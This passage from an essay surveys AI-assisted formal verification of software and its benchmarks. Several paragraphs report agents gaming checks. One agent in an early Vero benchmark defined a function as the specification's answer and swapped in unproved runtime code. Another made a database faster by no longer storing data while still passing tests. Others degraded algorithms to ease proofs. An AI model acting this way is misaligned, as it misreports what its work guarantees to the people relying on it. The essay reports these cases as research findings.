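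### Attackers with better tools

AI may also be raising L, the expected loss from bugs. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* describes how Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month of 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use similar models, and they need only one exploitable bug that defenders have missed.

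If a program has 100 exploitable bugs and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of finding each one, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If a better model raises the 1% to 5%, the chance of finding at least one exceeds 99%, and it is still 92% after the defenders fix half the bugs. A proof can instead rule out a whole class of bugs at once, such as out-of-bounds memory access. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues on similar grounds that the usual defences are no longer enough.

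This argument depends on bugs remaining after defenders have searched with the same models. Galois asks whether Mozilla will have to fix another 450 the next month, but doesn't estimate how many are left. If models could find nearly all the bugs in a program before its release, proof would add less. Attackers can also target whatever the proof leaves out. De Moura describes an encryption library whose running time depends on its secret key, so an attacker can learn about the key by measuring how long the library takes to run. Ordinary tests of the output would not reveal this leak, and a proof would rule it out only if the specification covered timing.

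The case is strongest for safety properties in widely used software, where the potential losses are large and the specification is comparatively easy to agree on.

### Freedom to rewrite

A proof can also help a model improve code, because it allows large changes without a person reviewing each one. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer meeting the requirement to store data. The result still passed every test. Lorica contrasts this with lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean with a proof that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. Agents rewrote the program repeatedly to make it faster, and could keep a change only if the proof still worked. Separate benchmarks measured whether the new version was an improvement.

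This protection depends on how much the specification settles. The full postcondition for LeetCode 34 allows only one answer for each valid input, so an agent could replace the entire search method without changing any result. With a looser specification, the program's behaviour could change in any way the specification allows. A proof would have protected the database only if the specification had required its data to be kept.

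zkSecurity, a security company, applies the idea to circuits for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a computation was done correctly without revealing private data. It calls a model combined with a proof assistant "a very clever and very expensive optimizing compiler". An ordinary compiler makes only general improvements, whereas a model can look for one that suits a particular problem. Since the proof covers the finished circuit, nobody has to trust the compiler.

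ImperialViolet describes a similar attempt with machine code. The plan was to let models optimise the code freely, then prove that it still matched a simple Lean function. The method worked for tiny functions, but neither the author nor several models could extend it to larger ones. One small published example needed more memory than the author's computer had.

### Proofs supplied with code completions

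Programmers who accept a model's suggestions as they type are unlikely to write a specification for each one. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, proposed a way to give them some protection anyway. Their "proof-carrying code completions" adapt Necula's scheme, with the company that runs the model as the supplier and the programmer as the recipient. The design works like this:

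1. The user chooses safety properties from a list written in ordinary language, such as a rule that no file path may contain "..". A team can make this choice once for all its projects.
2. Generated code can open files or do anything else dangerous only through a small set of approved functions. A generator turns the chosen properties into preconditions on those functions.
3. The model on the server receives the request, the approved functions with their preconditions, and some examples. It returns code with a proof that every dangerous call meets its precondition.
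4. The user's machine checks the proof. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

The user never writes a formal specification. Each dangerous call has its own precondition, so the verifier can check calls separately, even in an unfinished program. The user still has to trust the generator to produce preconditions strong enough to guarantee the chosen property whenever a call satisfies them.

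Kamran and colleagues built a prototype in Dafny and tried it in August 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4. The task was to write a function that adds a file name to the folder address /home/user/documents/. When asked for ordinary Python, GPT-4 simply joined the two. A user could then reach a file outside the documents folder by supplying the name ../../etc/passwd, in which each ".." moves up one folder. With the prototype, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny version that passed verification on the first attempt, using about 3,350 tokens. Queries cost about 11 cents on average.

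This was a single small task, and the researchers wrote the preconditions by hand because they had not yet built the generator. They also had to check that the preconditions GPT-4 added did not contradict one another. No input could satisfy contradictory preconditions, so the verifier would have accepted any code.

GPT-4 gave the Dafny function a precondition that the file name contains no dangerous pattern, so the calling code, not the function, has to reject dangerous names. If Dafny also verifies the calling code, it will require a proof that the name is safe, and the programmer will probably have to add a check where the name first enters the program. If the calling code is unverified, it can still pass in ../../etc/passwd.

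## The case for proving some parts and testing the rest

A third view is that the conflict between capability and verifiability depends on what a program does, which optimists and pessimists about proof both tend to overlook. Stronger models make it easy to prove code correct when people can define correct behaviour exactly. Otherwise, developers still have to rely on tests and judgement.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, explains this by comparing a program to a car. The database is like the engine, because engineers can say exactly what it should do. For example, looking up a name should return the value most recently stored under it. Network protocols are similar, since two machines can communicate only if their makers have agreed on precise rules. The user interface is more like the car seat. Its designers have guidelines, customer requests and their own taste,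 but no formula for a good seat. Keles accepts that people can prove particular facts about an interface, but doesn't think any single definition of correctness covers all of it.

Keles therefore wants people to stop talking about "formally verified software" and to say which properties of which program they have proved. The loose phrase did less harm when a proof took years of specialist work. People assumed that the CompCert and seL4 developers had proved something substantial, and other researchers reviewed the work and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has since increased the amount of "verified" software a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can examine.

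Keles also thinks a bug report is easier for a person to judge than a proof. A bug report describes one case, which anyone can confirm by running the program. A proof is a claim about every case. Nobody has to read its steps, but somebody has to check the definitions, the model of the machine and the prover, and a mistake in any of them can undermine the whole claim. With LeetCode 34, anyone can see that [−9, −8] is a wrong answer, but the missing line in the specification is much harder to spot. Still, a bug report establishes much less than a proof, and Amrollahi and colleagues think a whole test suite is harder to check than a specification.

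The boundary between the parts to prove and the parts to test may also move. *Simpler User Interfaces in an AI Future* points out that interfaces are complicated partly because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. An AI agent could instead use a plain list of everything a system can do, which is easier to specify. The post acknowledges that working out what users want is very hard today, but predicts that this will also become easier as AI agents take over more of the economy.

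### A proved core in an unproved shell

If only part of a program is suitable for proof, developers have to separate it from the rest. Proof assistants don't directly support side effects, such as reading a file or printing to the screen, so developers usually keep these apart from the pure functions, which only compute a result from their inputs.

Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, had AI agents build software this way. Their method has five steps:

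1. An agent turns the requirements, written in ordinary language, into a plan. The plan lists the data types, the pure functions, the properties to prove and the operations to leave in the shell. If the requirements leave something open, such as the size of an integer, the agent asks the user.
2. A coding agent writes the pure functions in Rocq, and a proving agent writes the formal properties and their proofs.
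3. Rocq checks the result. If a proof fails, Rocq displays the unfinished goal and the agent tries again. After repeated failures, the agent checks whether the theorem and the code still match the requirements.
4. An extraction tool discards the proofs and translates the functions into an ordinary language, in this case C++.
5. The agents connect the extracted code to a small shell that handles input, output and memory allocation. They prove nothing about the shell, so the finished program still needs testing.

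### The RISC-V interpreter

Fang and Xiong tried the method in May 2026 on an interpreter for RISC-V, a public standard for the instructions a processor carries out. The interpreter imitates a processor in software. It tracks the memory, 32 registers that each hold a number, and a program counter that holds the address of the current instruction.

The instruction JALR jumps to another part of the program and records where to return. It uses a destination register called rd, a source register called rs1 and a number called the offset. Suppose the program counter is 1000, rs1 contains 2001 and the offset is 4. JALR stores the return address, 1000 + 4 = 1004, in rd. It then adds the offset to rs1, which gives 2005, and clears the last binary digit to get an even address, 2004. The plan called for proofs of four properties:

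- **Return address:** rd receives the program counter plus 4, unless rd is register 0, which always contains zero.
- **Jump target:** the new program counter is the value of rs1 plus the offset, with the last binary digit cleared.
- **Even address:** the new program counter is always even.
- **Nothing else changes:** the memory, the other registers and the rest of the state stay the same.

Without the last property, a version of JALR could jump correctly, overwrite an unrelated register and still pass. The jump-target property covers the case where rd and rs1 are the same register, which testers might miss. In that case, code that stored the return address before reading rs1 would calculate the jump from 1004 instead of 2001.

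Claude Opus 4.7 completed all 47 instructions within 30 minutes, and nobody intervened after supplying the requirements. It wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, about half of them specifications and proofs. The extraction tool turned the functions into 2,848 lines of C++, and the shell added 88 more. The interpreter passed all 265 tests. Then, during 12 hours of fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, it ran on 98.2 million inputs without crashing or hanging.

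This is strong evidence that the method can work, but weaker evidence that the interpreter is correct. Nobody reviewed the specifications, and a language model also wrote the tests, so the same misreading of the RISC-V manual could appear in both. The fuzzing tested for crashes and hangs, so it could have missed a wrong answer. Fang and Xiong also assume that the extraction tool preserves the program's behaviour. Rocq's integers have no largest value, but the C++ code uses 64-bit integers. A similar difference caused the bug in Bentley's binary search. The plan keeps every machine word below 2³², so adding two of them can't overflow, but Rocq doesn't check the translation.

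The same agent didn't finish within 30 minutes with Dafny. The solver kept timing out without indicating what was wrong, whereas Rocq showed the agent which goal remained. One run can't show that Rocq is better in general, and models did better with Dafny than with Lean or Verus in *AlgoVeri*. The project was also unusually well suited to proof, because the manual defines every instruction and nearly all the work is pure computation.

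Amazon's developers divided the work differently for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. *How We Built Cedar (2024)* describes how they wrote a readable model in Lean and proved properties of it. They wrote the production program separately in Rust, then ran both on random inputs and compared the results. Both the proofs and the comparisons found bugs before release. This approach lets programmers use all of Rust, but only tests check that the production program behaves like the model.

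### What to verify first

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used codebases of fewer than 200,000 lines. Many people benefit when such code becomes safer. Even a limited proof, such as one of memory safety, can help, because memory errors cause about 70% of security vulnerabilities.

The size limit comes from a rough model of cost. The little data available suggests that the effort of proving a program correct grows with the square of its length. The post takes seL4 as its reference, at about 10,000 lines and 20 person-years. If AI makes the work s times faster, n lines would take

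20 × (n / 10,000)² / s person-years

The table applies this formula to the post's suggested candidates.

| Codebase | Purpose | Lines | Person-years without AI | Person-years if AI is 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Runs virtual machines for Amazon's cloud | 50,000 | 500 | 50 |
| zlib | Compresses data | 55,000 | 600 | 60 |
| libcurl | Transfers data over networks | 149,000 | 4,400 | 440 |
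| KVM | Runs virtual machines on Linux | 150,000 | 4,500 | 450 |
| SQLite | Stores data in phones and browsers | 156,000 | 4,900 | 490 |

According to this formula, if proof became a hundred times faster, developers could verify a program only ten times longer with the same effort. The formula also implies that dividing a program into parts reduces the work. Ten separate parts of 10,000 lines would take 200 person-years in total, compared with 2,000 for one program of 100,000 lines, although someone would also have to prove that the parts worked together.

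The estimates are based on a single project and don't include the work of writing specifications. The post's forecast that AI would speed up the work by three to ten times over the next few years now looks too low for safety properties. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

Cheaper proofs won't help if nobody uses the verified code. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that protects web connections, but it is little used. Applications written for OpenSSL, a popular alternative, would need rewriting to work with it. The post therefore advises funders to have a definite plan for adoption before they pay for a proof.

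### Bugs at the boundary

The main objection to proving only some parts is that failures concentrate where the proved code meets the rest. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems that each run across several computers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven involved the shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network and disk, and the other five were in specifications and verification tools. They found none in the proved protocols, despite searching for more than eight months.

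One of the systems, Verdi, used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't stop users from including these characters in their data. A user could therefore hide extra commands in a single request, causing the server to return wrong answers to later requests. Verdi also erased its old saved state before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between would lose data.

Other projects show a similar pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports no bugs in the compiler's verified parts, and most of the known bugs were in the unproved stage that prints the final assembly code. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of experience with HACL\*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux. The library has 245,000 lines of verified F\* and only 1,800 lines of unproved C stubs, yet users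 more often found bugs in the stubs than in the specifications.

Proved code can still fail, however. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries, one of which Bhargavan helps develop. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs.

On balance, this evidence supports proving the core. Fonseca and colleagues found that even mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs, so proof probably prevented such bugs in the verified systems they studied. But the evidence also shows why Keles wants a precise statement of what a proof covers. A user who hears only that Verdi is "verified" has no reason to suspect its handling of line breaks.

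Functions that have each been proved correct may still not work together. In *Function Contracts and Beyond*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one function that adds a number to a list and another that counts the list's items. The counting function requires the length to fit in a machine integer. If the adding function's specification guarantees only that it returns a list, nobody can prove that counting the list afterwards is safe. Their system, Accord, specifies which sequences of calls are allowed and proves that after each call, the next call's requirements are met.

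### Protecting the boundary

Developers can shrink the unproved part by proving properties of the compiled program, which is what the computer runs. They then don't have to trust the compiler or model every programming language separately. Keles welcomes this but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem, because the proof still depends on models of the processor and of how Linux runs programs. Developers can get those models wrong. *SafeJIT (2026)* describes an engine verified down to its machine code, in which two bugs were found only after the developers had a different AI model question their assumptions.

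A program can also check its assumptions while it runs. In *SecRef*, Andrici, Ahman and colleagues (2025) describe a verified program that grades a student's unverified code for sorting a list. Their system proves in advance that the student's code can't alter the grade, because the program never shares the memory that holds it. The system can't prove that the student's code sorts correctly, so the program checks the list afterwards. They proved that this combination is sound, provided the unverified code can't invent memory addresses, as C code can. The checks take time, and they detect errors without correcting them.

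Extraction can undo this kind of protection, because the translated program may run alongside code that breaks its assumptions. *Misquoted No More* (Andrici, Pribisova and colleagues, 2026) presents an extraction method that preserves the proved guarantees whatever code surrounds the program. In its example, a verified wrapper lets an unverified AI agent edit a file and then checks the result. So far the method handles only a small subset of F*, without general recursion.

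Finally, developers can concentrate their tests on the boundary. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that duplicates and reorders network messages, interrupts disk writes and simulates operating system errors. It detected 13 of their 16 bugs, but they designed it after finding those bugs, so it might do worse on new ones. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a separate trial in April 2026, with 105 million fuzzing runs on lean-zip, the verified compression program. The runs found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they exposed a crash in its unproved archive reader and a memory error in the Lean runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

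Concentrating tests this way works best when the shell is small. The shell of the RISC-V interpreter makes up 3% of its C++ code. In an app that is mainly user interface, the shell would make up most of the code, and proving the core would save testers little work.

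## Does requiring a proof weaken the code a model can write?

Even when a program is divided into a proved core and a tested shell, requiring a proof may weaken the code in the core. A model that has to prove its code might choose a slower algorithm, avoid useful language features, or run out of time before it finishes anything. Researchers could test for these effects by giving a model the same tasks with and without the proof requirement and comparing the results. Two benchmarks from 2026 come close to this comparison. VeriContest uses short competition problems, and Vero uses whole software repositories.

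### Competition problems in Rust

VeriContest, the source of the LeetCode 34 specification, dates from May 2026. It takes 722 problems from LeetCode and 284 from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Xie and colleagues wrote the specification, Rust code and Verus proof for 91 problems by hand, then had a coding agent write them for the rest under human review. The median problem has 33 lines of code, 26 of specification and 94 of proof.

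Xie and colleagues first tested ten models on coding, specification and proof separately, with one attempt per problem. For coding, they gave the models the English description and ran the resulting programs on every test, allowing one second for each. For specification, they checked whether the model's precondition and postcondition matched the reference versions. For proof, they supplied correct code and a correct specification, so the model only had to add invariants and other hints for Verus. Each model then had to produce all three parts from the description alone. The table gives the percentages for the four models that did best on this last task.

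| Model | Code | Specification | Proof | Product of the three | Actual end-to-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.51 | 57.16 | 13.82 | 7.7 | 6.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.14 | 22.56 | 12.92 | 2.7 | 3.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.43 | 27.24 | 12.52 | 3.3 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.84 | 17.30 | 13.52 | 2.2 | 3.48 |

GPT-5.5 wrote correct code almost every time but completed fewer than one proof in seven, even for code that Xie and colleagues had already proved correct.

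Multiplying its three separate scores gives 0.9751 × 0.5716 × 0.1382, or about 7.7%. This would predict the end-to-end score if success on each part of a problem were independent of success on the others, and if a model could prove its own code against its own specification as often as it can prove the reference code against the reference specification. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. A problem that is easy in one part tends to be easy in the others, which should push the actual score above the product, and three of the four models did score above it. GPT-5.5 scored slightly below. Its own code may have been harder to prove than the reference code, or it may have made more mistakes when it had to write everything at once, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

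Another comparison in the same experiment bears more directly on whether requiring a proof weakens code. Xie and colleagues also asked the models to write programs from both the English description and the correct formal specification. Although the models had more information about the task, all ten wrote correct code less often than they did from the description alone. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.51% to 84.49% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 95.43% to 80.62%. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least, falling to 89.86%. With the specification alone, GPT-5.5 scored 77.44%.

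Working with formal specifications did make the models' code worse, but the cause seems fairly shallow. Verus has special types for mathematical integers, which exist only in specifications and proofs, and the models often copied them into the running program. The program then failed to compile even if its algorithm was right. A compiler would report this error immediately, but the models had only one attempt. Xie and colleagues suspect that models have seen solutions to many English problems but to few formal specifications. If so, more training data should help.

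The benchmark provides less evidence about tasks that proof tools can't handle, because Xie and colleagues removed them. Their agent consulted five highly rated solutions to each problem and rejected those that seemed to need features missing from Verus, such as floating-point numbers and priority queues. They also discarded any problem that the agent and a human expert couldn't verify within about 40 minutes. A priority queue lets a program quickly find the smallest item in a changing collection. Without one, a programmer has to build and verify a replacement or search the whole collection each time. The high coding scores therefore come from problems that don't require this extra work.

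Provable code can be fast enough for the problems that remain. Xie and colleagues submitted all 1,006 proved reference programs to the contest websites, which accepted them within their time and memory limits. These limits are an ordinary performance requirement, although the selection favoured proved programs that meet them.

### Whole repositories in Lean

In larger programs, the choice of code affects many proofs at once. *Vero*, a benchmark by Ye, Lou and colleagues (August 2026), tests this with 43 repositories that they translated into Lean. Thirty came from Python libraries and 13 from projects that people had already verified in Dafny, Verus or Rocq. Each repository has several modules, with data types and specifications that the agent can't change. Together, the repositories contain 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove.

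Agents worked in two modes. In proof-only mode, they received the code and had to prove it correct. In code-and-proof mode, they also had to write the functions. They had 90 minutes for each repository and could run Lean at any time. A repository counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification in it.

| Agent | Solved when writing code and proofs | Solved when writing proofs only |
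|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning effort | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

Supplying the code made little difference to the strongest agent, which did slightly better when it wrote the code itself, so writing the code was probably not the main obstacle. The agent's median repository ended with 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof. Solved and unsolved runs contained similar amounts of code, but the solved ones had roughly twice as much proof.

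Every agent failed on ten of the repositories in both modes. For example, in a small blockchain program called piggybank, every agent proved the same 17 of the 23 specifications and failed on the same six. The 17 concern a single call to the program, such as the rule that depositing a negative amount must fail. The other six concern every state that the blockchain can reach through any sequence of calls. Proving them requires a statement that stays true after each call, much like the loop invariant for binary search, and no agent found one, even when it was free to rewrite the code.

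More computation helped, at least up to a point. Raising GPT-5.5 from medium to extra-high effort in code-and-proof mode increased the number of repositories it solved from two to 27 and roughly tripled the cost, from $928 to $2,865. That is about $106 per solved repository, although Ye and colleagues had to estimate part of the cost.

The totals in the two modes are similar, but the sets of solved repositories differ considerably. Four agents and 43 repositories give 172 agent-repository pairs. In 26 pairs the agent solved the repository in both modes, in 13 only when it wrote the code, and in 17 only when it received the code.

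Letting agents write their own code helped most clearly in a repository called munkres. It solves the assignment problem, which is to match n workers to n jobs, one each, at the lowest total cost, given the cost of each worker doing each job. The supplied program uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method. Its 409 lines keep track of several kinds of marks on a table of costs, and a proof has to show how those marks lead to the cheapest assignment. Claude Opus 4.8 and both versions of GPT-5.5 avoided this by writing a 164-line program that lists every possible assignment and keeps the cheapest. Its proof follows the specification closely, and all three agents proved all 19 specifications. With the supplied program, every agent proved only 12, and the seven left unproved included the claims that the assignment was the best possible.

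The same freedom created new ways to fail. When Claude Opus 4.8 was given the code in a repository for Huffman coding, a compression method, it proved 116 of 127 specifications. When it had to write the code itself, it left three functions empty in one module, so the project no longer compiled and the model scored zero. Seven of the 344 runs ended with a broken module like this.

Changing a function can also break proofs in other modules that depend on it. In 65 of the 82 successful runs, at least five specifications relied on the same helper theorem, so one bad change could have undone a lot of work. But agents can sometimes repair the damage. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes a small Rocq project in which AI agents were good at updating existing proofs after a change and adding missing lemmas in other files. Spiwack had found this one of the most tedious parts of proving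 programs by hand. If agents make such repairs easy, programmers have less reason to keep poor code just because they have already proved it.

Most of the lost solutions in Vero had a simpler cause, which was that writing the code took time Claude Opus 4.8 needed for the proofs. Opus left 1,095 specifications unproved when it also had to write the code, and it hadn't attempted 1,074 of them. After 30 minutes it had written a median of 195 lines of proof, while GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort had written 883. This is a real drawback of the combined task, but a longer time limit might remove much of it.

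Agents also missed chances to make their proofs easier. In a repository for polynomial arithmetic, Opus wrote its own version of a small function and then tried to prove that it matched the reference version. The same lemma appears in 16 of its working files. Since the agent controlled the code, it could have copied the reference definition and made the proof trivial. It proved 17 of 48 specifications. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern across the agents, which settled on an implementation early and kept working on the proofs when they got stuck. A model that went back and simplified its code might prove more without getting better at proofs.

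### Easier to prove, slower to run

The simpler munkres program is much slower than the one it replaced. With n workers there are n! possible assignments, or about 3.6 million for 10 workers and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20. At a billion assignments per second, checking all of them for 20 workers would take about 77 years. The Hungarian algorithm takes at most on the order of n⁴ steps, or about 160,000 for 20 workers. Ye and colleagues didn't time the two programs, but they say the replacement would be unusable in production.

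Here the requirement for a proof weakened the code. The agents didn't cheat, because their program always gives a correct answer and the specifications don't limit running time. The models that Li and colleagues tested exploited the same omission by writing exponential-time programs. A benchmark that also ran each program on large inputs with a time limit, as VeriContest does for code, would have rejected the replacement.

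Other simplifications probably weaken the code very little. In a repository of linked-list functions, Claude Sonnet 5 replaced a handwritten routine with the merge sort from Lean's standard library, which already includes proofs that the merge sort's output is sorted and contains the same items as the input. Sonnet 5 proved all 109 specifications with this change, compared with 81 for the supplied code. A human programmer would often prefer the library routine too. GPT-5.5 made a similar change in another repository, where it could prove every specification with either version. Across the five cases of substitution that Ye and colleagues identified, the agents proved all 250 specifications with their own code and 201 with the supplied code.

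Spiwack saw the same pressure in his project, a small SAT solver, which looks for a way to make a logical formula true. He wrote the specifications and almost nothing else, leaving the code and proofs to AI agents. The agents sometimes made an algorithm worse because that version was easier to prove correct. Once, an agent duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a revision was correct. Spiwack concluded that he still had to read the code carefully, since even a complete specification of its results wouldn't show how the code reached them.

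He guesses that generating the proofs took about 100 times as many tokens as generating the code, and he usually used up his weekly allowance in under two days. He wrote the main invariant himself, in about 50 lines, but left out parts of it at first, so the agents spent a long time trying to prove something that was wrong. The project went much faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but he thinks he could have written the program without the proof in less time. These are one developer's estimates from one small project, but he wrote his doctorate on proving programs correct, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the effort involved.

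An agent in an early version of Vero cheated to get both an easy proof and a fast program. It had to write a function that finds the shortest path through a network. It defined the function as whatever answer the specification called for, which made the proof trivial but left nothing a computer could run. It then used a Lean feature that substitutes different code when the program runs, and supplied a real shortest-path algorithm. The proof didn't cover that algorithm. Comparing outputs didn't expose the trick, because the algorithm's outputs matched the reference program's on all 20,440 networks that Ye and colleagues generated. They now reject any submitted implementation that uses the feature.

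In de Moura's version of this idea, the agent proves that the fast program always gives the same output as a simple one. The agents that sped up lean-zip, the verified compression program, worked under a similar rule. Besides the guarantee that decompression restores the original file, kirancodes.me lists proofs about the DEFLATE compression format, Huffman coding and the CRC32 checksum. An agent could, for example, replace a bit-by-bit checksum with one that looks up whole bytes in a table, as long as it could still prove the required theorems.

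With this method, the proof is still hard when the faster program relies on a deeper idea. In munkres, the agents would still have to write the proof they avoided by changing the program, which shows that the Hungarian algorithm always finds an assignment with a total cost as low as that of the best one on the full list.

Proof itself doesn't slow a program down, because Lean, Rocq and Verus use the proof while checking the program and leave it out of the code that runs. A proof can even allow faster code. If it shows that an index always lies inside an array, the program doesn't have to test the index each time it reads an item. Necula and Lee used proofs to avoid such run-time checks in kernel extensions in the 1990s. Whether proved code is slower in practice therefore depends on which algorithm someone manages to prove correct, and on whether the specification or a separate test requires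 speed. Counting solved specifications doesn't measure speed, so a fair comparison would run the proved program and the best unproved one on the same machine and inputs.

### How quickly models have improved

The results from 2025 look much worse than those from 2026, but differences between the models explain only part of the gap. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write code and proofs for them. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes possibly faulty code from an English description. Models succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. On the simpler task of verifying existing Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

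In another 2025 benchmark, *VERINA*, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of 189 Lean tasks and good specifications for 52.3%, but completed only about 5% of the proofs. Tests from that year made proof seem far beyond the models, at least in Lean.

Yao's MIT master's thesis from May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, shows how much the results depended on the way researchers ran the models. Yao took 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark, including all 189 from Verina, and first used nearly the same method as Bursuc and colleagues, with reasoning turned off. The model had five attempts, each in a new conversation, and was given the errors from the previous attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks, only slightly more than the 22.5% that GPT-5 had solved in 2025.

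Yao then let the model reason before answering, see its earlier attempts, and search Lean's mathematical library for useful theorems. With these changes, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks within 10 calls to the model and 95.0% within 50. It solved 96.3% of the Verina tasks. A benchmark that looked hard in 2025 was nearly solved in the spring of 2026, although these figures aren't directly comparable with o3's 5%, because the tasks had different requirements and o3 had a single attempt.

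The extra calls mattered most on the hardest group, 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers. GPT-5.4 solved 20 of them within 20 calls and 42 within 30. Anyone who stopped the experiment after 20 calls would have badly underestimated the model. Weaker models solved fewer tasks with the same tools and 50 calls. GPT-5.4 mini solved 57.0% of all 423 tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 38.1%.

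GPT-5.4 came close to solving every Verina task in the same month that the newer GPT-5.5 completed only 13.82% of the proofs in VeriContest. The VeriContest problems are probably harder, and Verus has its own pitfalls, but GPT-5.5 also had just one attempt at each proof, which helps explain the gap. Low scores from single attempts are weak evidence about what a model can prove with tools and time.

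Yao gave his models the specifications. Writing them remained much harder, according to *VeriBench* by Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026). Their benchmark has 884 tasks and is an expanded version of the one Amrollahi and colleagues used. An agent receives an ordinary Python program and must translate it into Lean, decide which theorems would show that it is correct, and prove them. They tested OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code agent with Sonnet 4.6 on the core tasks. Lean accepted every file the agents produced as well formed, although such a file can still contain unfinished proofs.

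The agents mostly chose different theorems from those in the human-curated reference files. On a scale from 0 to 1, their theorems scored at most 0.105 for equivalence to the reference theorems, and no system scored above 0.156. A language model assigned these scores, and nobody calibrated it directly against human ratings. A theorem can also be useful without being equivalent to the reference. The exact scores are therefore uncertain, but the gap is large and consistent with the results from VeriContest, where only GPT-5.5 could write a correct specification more than half the time.

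Miranda and colleagues also mention CLEVER, a benchmark that asks for both a specification and a proved program. Early models fully solved only one of its 161 tasks. By 2026, Claude Code could solve nearly all of them with feedback from the compiler, according to a study they cite. For small programs, then, low proof scores have often reflected when and how models were tested more than any lasting conflict between code and proof.

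### What the verifier's feedback adds

A verifier shows whether a proof works and, if not, where it fails. Xie and colleagues measured how much this feedback helped GPT-5.5 on 200 VeriContest problems. With ten independent attempts at each proof, the model succeeded at least once on 20.5% of the problems. In a separate trial, it had ten rounds to repair each proof using its previous attempt and Verus's error messages, and it succeeded on 48.5%.

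Independent attempts helped surprisingly little. GPT-5.5 solved 10.5% of the problems with one attempt. If every problem had given it the same 10.5% chance each time, ten attempts would have solved

1 − (1 − 0.105)¹⁰ ≈ 67%

The actual figure was 20.5%, which means some problems were well within the model's reach and others were almost out of reach. When the model started over on a problem it had failed, it usually failed again. Error messages gave it new information, so it could solve problems it would otherwise have kept failing. A weak model may not be able to use that information. GLM-4.7-Flash solved 2.5% of the problems no matter how many rounds of repair it had.

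Tan tested a more elaborate way to use feedback, keeping the model (GPT-5.3 Codex) fixed and changing how it searched for a proof in Lean. The model solved 12 of 26 tasks (46.2%) when it wrote a complete solution and had five chances to repair it. Tan then had the system break a proof into smaller lemmas, work on each separately, and combine the results, while another AI agent reviewed the proof attempts and suggested revisions. This approach solved 18 tasks (69.2%).

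The increase from 46.2% to 69.2% measures the value of organising the search, not of having a verifier, because the model had the verifier's feedback in both cases. Adding verifier-guided repair to an earlier version of the system raised its score from 7 tasks to 14, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the feedback. The sample was also small and unusual, since Tan had chosen tasks the model had failed to solve in an initial run. The reported cost rose from $18.85 to $132.69, so the six extra tasks cost about $19 each.

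Coordinating several agents can also make the search worse. Yao built a system in which one agent proposed strategies and sent other agents to try them, each for up to five turns. With GPT-5.4 and a limit of 50 calls, it solved 67.8% of the 423 tasks, while a single agent that kept working within the same limit solved 95.0%. A later version needed fewer tokens for tasks of medium difficulty, but the single agent still did better on the hardest ones. Dividing the work seems to help when the pieces are independent, but it hurts when an agent needs to remember many failed attempts before it finds the right idea.

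Feedback during training can also improve a model permanently. After Tan removed the weak specifications from his training tasks, he let the model see the verifier's response and try again. The share of Dafny tasks it solved rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

In an October 2026 result from Ma and colleagues, Qwen models given such training also got better at repairing Python projects. This suggests that the training doesn't harm ordinary coding, as it might if it taught a model to prefer programs that are easy to prove. But the projects' own tests decided which repairs counted, and such tests may miss a slower algorithm. To check for the problem seen in munkres, researchers would have to train a model on proofs alone and compare the speed and correctness of its ordinary code before and after.

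### Working code and secure code

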